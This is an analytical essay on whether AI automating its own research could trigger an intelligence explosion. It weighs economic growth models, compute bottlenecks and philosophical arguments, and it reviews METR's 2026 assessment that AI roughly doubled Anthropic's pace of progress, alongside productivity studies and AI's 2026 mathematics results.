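Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has done much of the work on this ratio. He co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper relies on central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. If the ratio stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

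Those estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI publication that is mostly about how little we can conclude from them. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. But fields borrow from one another. For example, language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

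*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate of the ratio with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which ranges from progress that fades to a violent explosion. Li and colleagues also give the central values that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. That λ is well above the maximum that Jones's reasoning about duplicated effort allows. Either AI research differs from other research in this respect, or the data cannot separate λ from β.

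The forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research and how far software is from its ultimate limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. This paper and an earlier one by Daniel Eth and Davidson draw heavily on the same set of estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

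### What happens when something runs short

The calculation so far assumes that AI labour can replace everything else that research needs. But training and testing new methods also takes computing power, and Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with figures from OpenAI for 2022–2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language-model software threefold. With computing power weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly than that, so the ratio is about 0.96, just under the threshold.

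Shortages reduce it further. With the same weights, research effort in the simplest standard formula is

K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is computing power for experiments. Eight times as many AI researchers with the same chips then do only twice as much. The ratio has to be divided by three, which turns the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 into 0.4 to 0.6. On that assumption, better software alone can't cause an explosion. But the weights come from the way companies divide their research budgets, and they may not hold when AI researchers outnumber today's staff by a factor of a thousand.

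That formula sets no maximum on what extra labour can achieve. A more general one does:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers makes research 32 times as fast. Davidson gives a figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If ρ is −1, research becomes at most twice as fast. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into 12 days, which could easily be too fast for anyone to steer. But it would not last, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Once adding labour no longer helps, progress slows until more chips arrive.

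The history of AI research is some evidence against a very low maximum. The amount of computing power per researcher has changed enormously without either computing power or researchers becoming a hard limit. The objection is stronger if research requires experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of those as models grow. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far that will work.

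Tasks that AI can't do are another limit. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. For research to speed up further, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks. In a model by Davidson and others, which covers both software and hardware, AI could in principle do this fast enough for an explosion, but there is no good evidence on which tasks AI will remain unable to do.

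Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI research is better placed than most fields because an AI can test a change to a program and learn from the result, whereas in biology it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one condition. When AI methods become 1% more efficient, new ideas become harder or easier to find, and the AI that looks for them becomes more capable. Without extra people or chips, progress accelerates only if these two changes together raise the rate of further discoveries by more than 1%. This condition can fail even when AI does all the research.

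Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for self-improvement to run away, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, so the effect would have to become about 1.7 times as strong. Naam estimated that it would have to become five to ten times as strong. The 9% is a rough calculation based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but it has been rising recently. Even if it passes 15%, a later shortage could push the effect back below the threshold.

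### Faster than exponential, without reaching infinity

In the equation with A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula.

Suppose the growth rate is some other function of capability, f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times from the starting point to infinity gives the time needed to reach infinite capability, and there is a mathematical singularity only if that time is finite. It is finite for A^1.001 but infinite for A × log A. In the second case capability still overtakes every exponential, because it grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

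Growth of this kind could arise if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, for instance by learning from one another. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in 2003. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Shrinking doubling times are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it will multiply about 310-fold in a year, but it will never become infinite at any finite date. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether capability would become infinite in finite time, because that depends on how f behaves at levels nobody has reached.

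### The time around the loop

Ord's second correction concerns time. Each round of self-improvement takes a while because people or AI systems have to design the new system, train it and put it to work. He calls the length of one round the generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity in the mathematical sense is impossible, however much each generation improves. Only a finite number of generations fit into a decade, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, however short. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which improvements reach the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central values, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months but never becomes infinite.

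Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to grow without limit over the generations. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, however fast capability grows. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

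The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the work of designing them. After one doubling the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the fourth three months. If this continues, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But factories also need time to build each new generation of chips, however fast the AI designs it.

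AI research contains many feedback loops of different lengths. Replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of gains if the model itself stayed the same.

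Ord finds it plausible that the generation time has a minimum and that each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. An explosion might then have four phases. First, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. Growth then becomes exponential again, at the much higher speed of AI research, and finally levels off near a ceiling. The second phase would look like an approaching singularity, and how it ends depends mainly on the shortest generation time companies can achieve. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than another estimate of r.

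### The population formula for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted this formula to about two thousand years of estimates of the world's population:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket shrinks to zero in mid-November 2026, when the formula reaches infinity. The date passed three weeks ago.

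| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The formula had a plausible mechanism. More people had more ideas, which produced more food and better medicine, which kept more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer later found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the past million years, so exponential growth at a constant rate fits that history badly.

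The mechanism broke down soon after the article came out. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, because families in richer and better educated societies had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to more births. Nobody could have seen this in the earlier data, because no society had been rich enough for long enough.

The forecast still looked good in 1990, when it was only about 6% too low. By then the formula required the population to grow by 2.7% a year, but the real rate was below 2% and falling. This failure didn't show in the totals because the actual population had been slightly ahead of the curve. Checking the growth rate would have revealed it decades earlier, which is a good reason to watch AI's doubling times more closely than its record scores.

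Even if births had not fallen, the population could not have become infinite, because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. This doesn't mean that hyperbolic growth in AI would stop early. The world's population has nearly tripled since 1960, and a formula can describe a very large change even if it fails long before the date at which it predicts infinity.

### How chance spreads the date

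In an October paper, Li and colleagues added chance to the model that Chan and colleagues use. In their version, ideas arrive at random and each one improves the software by a fixed percentage. If the returns ratio is above 1, better software makes the ideas come faster.

They prove that, regardless of chance, an explosion is certain if the ratio is above 1 and never happens otherwise. Chance does affect the date, and the size of that effect depends on whether progress consists of many small ideas or a few large ones. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values and starts from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

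| Gain from each idea | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Acceleration detectable after | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

These are illustrations of the mathematics, and Li and colleagues say that nobody should read them as forecasts for AI.

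The last two columns describe an unrealistically well-informed observer. She sees every idea as it arrives, knows the original pace, and knows exactly how much faster ideas would come if progress were accelerating. She must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea improves the software's quality by 1%, she can tell with most of the time still ahead of her. If each idea doubles the quality, she needs nine ideas, and by then research is moving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

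In practice, observers see papers, AI releases and benchmark scores, and often disagree about which ideas mattered. They may also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's internal records. Without such evidence, they can expect to do worse than the table shows.

The model's forecasts also don't become more precise, relative to the time left, as the date approaches. With doubling-sized ideas, the time left always averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time must therefore start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

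Uncertainty about the returns ratio matters even more than chance. Li and colleagues turned the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 into a probability distribution, which gives the ratio a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. When the ratio is only slightly above 1, an explosion is guaranteed but may take a very long time. Someone can therefore be confident that the loop will eventually run away and still doubt that this will happen this decade.

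### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have argued about the same loop without trying to estimate r. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers defined AI+ as AI more intelligent than the cleverest human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
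3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line applies only if no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate decision to stop or other obstacle prevents it. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades and the other two phrases to mean within centuries. The argument could be sound without supporting a date in the 2020s.

The second premise assumes that people will create AI by a method they can extend, such as by adding computing power or improving the learning algorithm. Progress since 2010 has mostly supported this. The third premise is harder to defend. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can be better than the last by at least the same percentage. In Ord's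 terms, this guarantees that capability grows without limit but not that the time between generations shrinks, so the result could be ordinary exponential growth.

Without the thesis, the series can stall. If a gain of 10% makes possible a gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain over all generations is only about 21%. Chalmers expected the opposite, arguing that a modest difference in ability between people can lead to a huge difference in what they design. He gave Alan Turing as an example. But Turing's case shows at most that one step up can matter a great deal, and the argument depends on every later step mattering as well.

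David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given enough evidence for such sustained growth. He considers the claim extraordinary, so he asks for unusually good evidence. He also points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

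The growth equation already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, as β. The usual example is chip research, where keeping density doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over that time density doubled about 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might with AI researchers running on the chips, there would have been far more researchers than needed. So the example doesn't show that a self-improvement loop must fade, but this reasoning depends heavily on labour being the only thing in short supply, and chip companies also had to build ever more expensive factories.

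His point about modest gains depends partly on how one measures them. Chess programs improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, while computing power grew exponentially. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord notes, and those odds grew exponentially. The choice of scale can also change whether growth is faster than exponential, but it usually doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together.

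There are exceptions, and they support Thorstad's view, because explosive growth in one measure need not bring explosive growth in the others. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, whatever their length. That AI could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at work that no program can mark. Software could also become vastly more efficient without becoming good at everything.

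On bottlenecks, Thorstad's doubts are close to the economists'. Chan and colleagues take an explosion seriously but describe the evidence as preliminary. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than fit more curves to old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much less those with limited computing power discover.

Thorstad's argument, however, is about AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. AI far less intelligent than that could still overwhelm the institutions meant to control it. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research exactly ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. Doubling times would not keep shrinking, so no curve would reach infinity, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

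## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best measurement of how much AI speeds up its own development covers only one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and concludes that AI is probably the main reason.

METR had not expected such a large effect, because ideas get harder to find and some progress comes from adding computing power, which better research doesn't provide. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes in TheZvi. Within days of the report, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

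### What METR saw

The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trains its models, and figures for computing power, staff, code and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests, but METR got more than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's scores.

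The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The plot includes three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Their scores fit a lasting increase in the pace of progress better than a one-off jump. From the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump and that progress then continued at its old pace. After a one-off jump, later scores stay the same distance above the old trend line, whereas after a lasting increase they move further and further above it. Adding the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, according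 to Infobae.

### How uncertain the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A capabilities index has no natural unit, so whoever builds it has to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. If that assumption puts the hardest tasks too far apart, the latest models will seem to have improved more than they did. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

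METR also drew on evidence other than the index for its overall judgment of "around twice" (range 1.3 to 3), and its staff disagreed among themselves.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from the choice of baseline. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly. Anthropic had no reasoning models at the start of that period but had them throughout the more recent year, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve faster than others on most public measures.

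Like the public measures, the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and METR lists this as a reason its estimate may be too high. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

Readers can't weigh most of this evidence for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR acknowledged that even the people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

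Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, but it gets stronger as the evidence does, so it would always justify hiding the best evidence.

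METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up, but its safety policy imposes obligations if the pace doubles.

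The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

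METR published a companion report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her conclusion depends on which period is used as the baseline. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, twice that pace may still be less than twice Anthropic's fastest sustained rate.

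### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute grows every year, but the growth rate hasn't risen, so METR is confident that compute doesn't explain the company's acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

The share of the speedup that comes from AI matters because only that part belongs to the feedback loop. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it used to be and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then progress without AI would still be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). Adding 0.72 to the old rate of 1 instead gives about 1.7, the figure used for the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.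 METR's other figures give very different results.

| Progress compared with the old rate | Speed-up from AI if it explains half the increase | Speed-up from AI if it explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 times | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 |

The argument that AI is the main cause of the acceleration is based partly on how long it has lasted. Rodriguez argues that a round of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not keep it going for a year. This is a stronger argument against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because a company that keeps adding good researchers can stay faster for a long time. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

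Another described a change that AI more clearly caused. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and with AI they now try many more ideas. This is good evidence that AI has changed how people work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it has sped up progress, because the skipped experiments were probably the ones researchers thought least promising.

If METR is right that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and AI mattered most by October 2026, then either the other causes contributed less as AI contributed more, or total progress sped up during the year and a single line fitted to the scores would not show it. The second possibility would be more worrying, because the current pace would then be above the average of 1.9. The published evidence does not show which happened.

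### Why a faster engineer does not make an equally faster laboratory

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5.

Even if every answer were accurate, the company as a whole would be less than 12 times as fast. A ten-week project might consist of four weeks of programming, four of waiting for models to train, and two of choosing the idea and interpreting the results. If AI made the programming 12 times as fast, the project would take about 6.3 weeks, which is about 1.6 times as fast overall. If programming took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

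She can start another project while she waits, but so can her colleagues, and they all need the same chips. If computing power has a weight of two thirds and staff one third, as in the combined inputs earlier, making everyone 12 times as productive would raise research effort only 2.3-fold.

Better research is also only one source of progress. If, for example, half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from adding computing power at a rate that hasn't changed, the other half would have to go 2.8 times as fast to make the total 1.9 times as fast. With the same weights, staff would have to be about 22 times as productive, well above even their own estimates. These figures are inconsistent. The weight on labour may be too low, hiring and other changes may have contributed a good deal, or the index may overstate how much progress has sped up.

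Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of this kind. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was that valuable to Anthropic, and said that believing it would radically shorten its own timelines.

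The definition is useful because people can easily answer a different question. An engineer who has just watched an AI do a day's programming in half an hour may report that speedup and forget the afternoon she spent in meetings. If she also used AI for something she would never otherwise have bothered to do, such as making a chart more attractive, she may count the full time it would have taken her without AI.

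METR's November findings don't show that Redwood Research was wrong. A laboratory can double its pace without a fourfold gain for each employee if it also hires well, and the fourfold claim was about an earlier model. But Redwood Research's reasoning implies that a real fourfold gain would be alarming, so anyone who takes the polls at face value should find them more alarming than METR's report.

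#### Counting code

Records of what people produced don't depend on their memories. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he concluded from several standard economic models that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive. He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree.

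A simple model shows how this kind of calculation works. Let research output be

code^s × other work^(1−s)

where s is the importance of code. If s is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or 2.8. If s is a quarter, the factor is only 1.7. The result also depends heavily on what the extra code is worth. AI often writes longer programs than a person would, and when code is cheap, people ask for tests, tools and throwaway scripts that they would once have done without. If only half the increase is useful, so that useful code has risen fourfold, the factor for s of one half falls from 2.8 to 2.

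The various measures at Anthropic differ by more than a factor of six, mostly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Multiplier | Compared with | What could make it too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own speed, October 2026 | about 12 | Working without AI | Quick answers, and people thinking only of tasks that suit AI |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2021–2024 | Longer or less useful code |
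| Growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 | Before October 2025 | A slow baseline, and training aimed at tasks that are easy to check |

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence and has been wary of Anthropic's surveys for some time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied on a survey of how staff used its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the answers showed little about the level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. Six months later, METR found something close to this.

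### The developers who were slower than they thought

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of a randomized trial it ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers and gave them 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

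The estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects were large and mature and the programmers already knew them well, and the AI models are now nearly two years out of date. For these reasons, the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened remains more useful, because it concerns how well people judge their own speed. They had done the work themselves and had no reason to flatter AI, yet they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

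METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with some of the same programmers and a larger group of new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and the new ones about 4% less. The intervals around both estimates included no effect and a slight slowdown, but the change from the first trial suggests that AI had become more useful.

METR did not trust these estimates, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, since they might have been randomly assigned to do those tasks without it.

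Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25% of her time. If she keeps three of the five tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. Randomization still makes the comparison valid for the tasks she submits, but those tasks are no longer typical of her job. The real trial therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, by an unknown amount.

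Timing tasks had also become harder. In the first trial, programmers mostly did one thing at a time, so time per task was a sensible measure of productivity. But a programmer running several AI agents at once may spend an hour on something else while one of them finishes a task, and it isn't obvious how much of that hour to count.

The two trials and the polls inside Anthropic are hard to compare because they involve different people, models and kinds of work, so the 19% slowdown and the poll results don't refute each other. But the trials are a good reason to prefer records of a company's achievements to its employees' impressions, as METR did in November.

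### How much of the research AI does by itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have both estimated how far AI can do research without step-by-step guidance. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks staff give them. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

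These percentages have different denominators. Anthropic's is a share of all work at the company, including work that nobody would give to an AI, while OpenAI's covers only tasks that someone chose to hand over. If OpenAI's researchers began handing over harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improved. Anthropic also used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work, so its percentage could be too high if those models gave AI too much credit.

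OpenAI's results vary widely by task. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An average would hide that gap, and the harder task would hold back any project that needed both. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which shows that the company thinks the help is worth having, but not how much it speeds up research.

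The 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic would not by itself explain a doubling in speed. If that work took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The rest of a doubling would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits the staff's account of AI as mainly an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR did see signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself.

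Benjamin Todd, whom TheZvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the research grew more than 26-fold in the six months from February, but it would reach 100% before growing another fourfold. How long the rest takes depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, and a company presumably hands over the easy ones first.

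### What other laboratories could settle

This analysis covers only Anthropic, whose staff, training methods and history differ from those of other companies. The most useful next step would be for METR or a similar group to repeat the analysis at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff could first use those models.

If those companies also sped up after October 2025, and the ones that relied most on AI sped up most, AI would be the likely cause. If they all sped up equally even though some used AI much more than others, a shared cause such as a new training method would be more plausible. If only Anthropic sped up, even though its rivals used AI just as heavily, it may have been catching up after a slow period or hiring better people.

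Companies also differ in how many chips they have. Studying one with plenty of AI labour but few chips for experiments would show how much a shortage of computing power slows research. This is the quantity that people modelling self-improvement most need, and Anthropic's redactions hide it. For a fair comparison, someone outside the companies would have to score all the models on the same tests, including open-ended work that the companies had not trained them for.

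Comparisons between companies would still be inconclusive, because companies that use more AI also differ in other ways. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving each new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the others. An employer can decide who gets which tools, so staff could not withdraw the tasks that suit AI best, as METR's programmers did. The teams would have to work on separate projects, or the faster half would help the slower half and make the difference harder to detect. Even then, a month would probably be too short to show whether the extra experiments led to better models. The company would also lose some of the benefit of its newest model for that month, which may put it at a serious disadvantage to competitors.

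## From test scores to useful work and economic change

Anthropic's faster pace matters to everyone else only if its models gain skills useful at work and employers use them. The most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Most paid work can't be checked this way, so a client or manager has to decide whether the result is good enough, and often someone has to work out first what needs doing.

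### Mathematics, where a computer checks the answer

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer, and a program checks the model's answer against it. When Epoch AI added the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, which means that scores on it no longer distinguish the best models.

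Corrections to the test explain a little of the rise. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI found and fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, which raised scores. If 42% of Tier 4 was also faulty, the grading program marked every answer to a faulty problem wrong, and the best model at launch could solve faulty and sound problems equally often, then its 5% came entirely from the sound 58% of the problems. Its corrected score would be about 9%.

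The program checks only the final answer, so a model can score without a proof, for instance by spotting a pattern and trusting it. That shortcut wouldn't work for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line, and it determines how closely the number of primes follows mathematicians' estimates. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the 17-million-line proof with Claude in about six weeks and published it on 20 November 2026.

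The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day by checking that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof relied on no unproved assumptions, and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The last check matters because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also compile.

Alpöge chose the problem and steered Claude towards combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand all of the argument. In October OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, mostly by combining known ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, as saying that the new result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

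Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann Hypothesis proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including building better AI. TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, which quotes him, adds that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say AI was just solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

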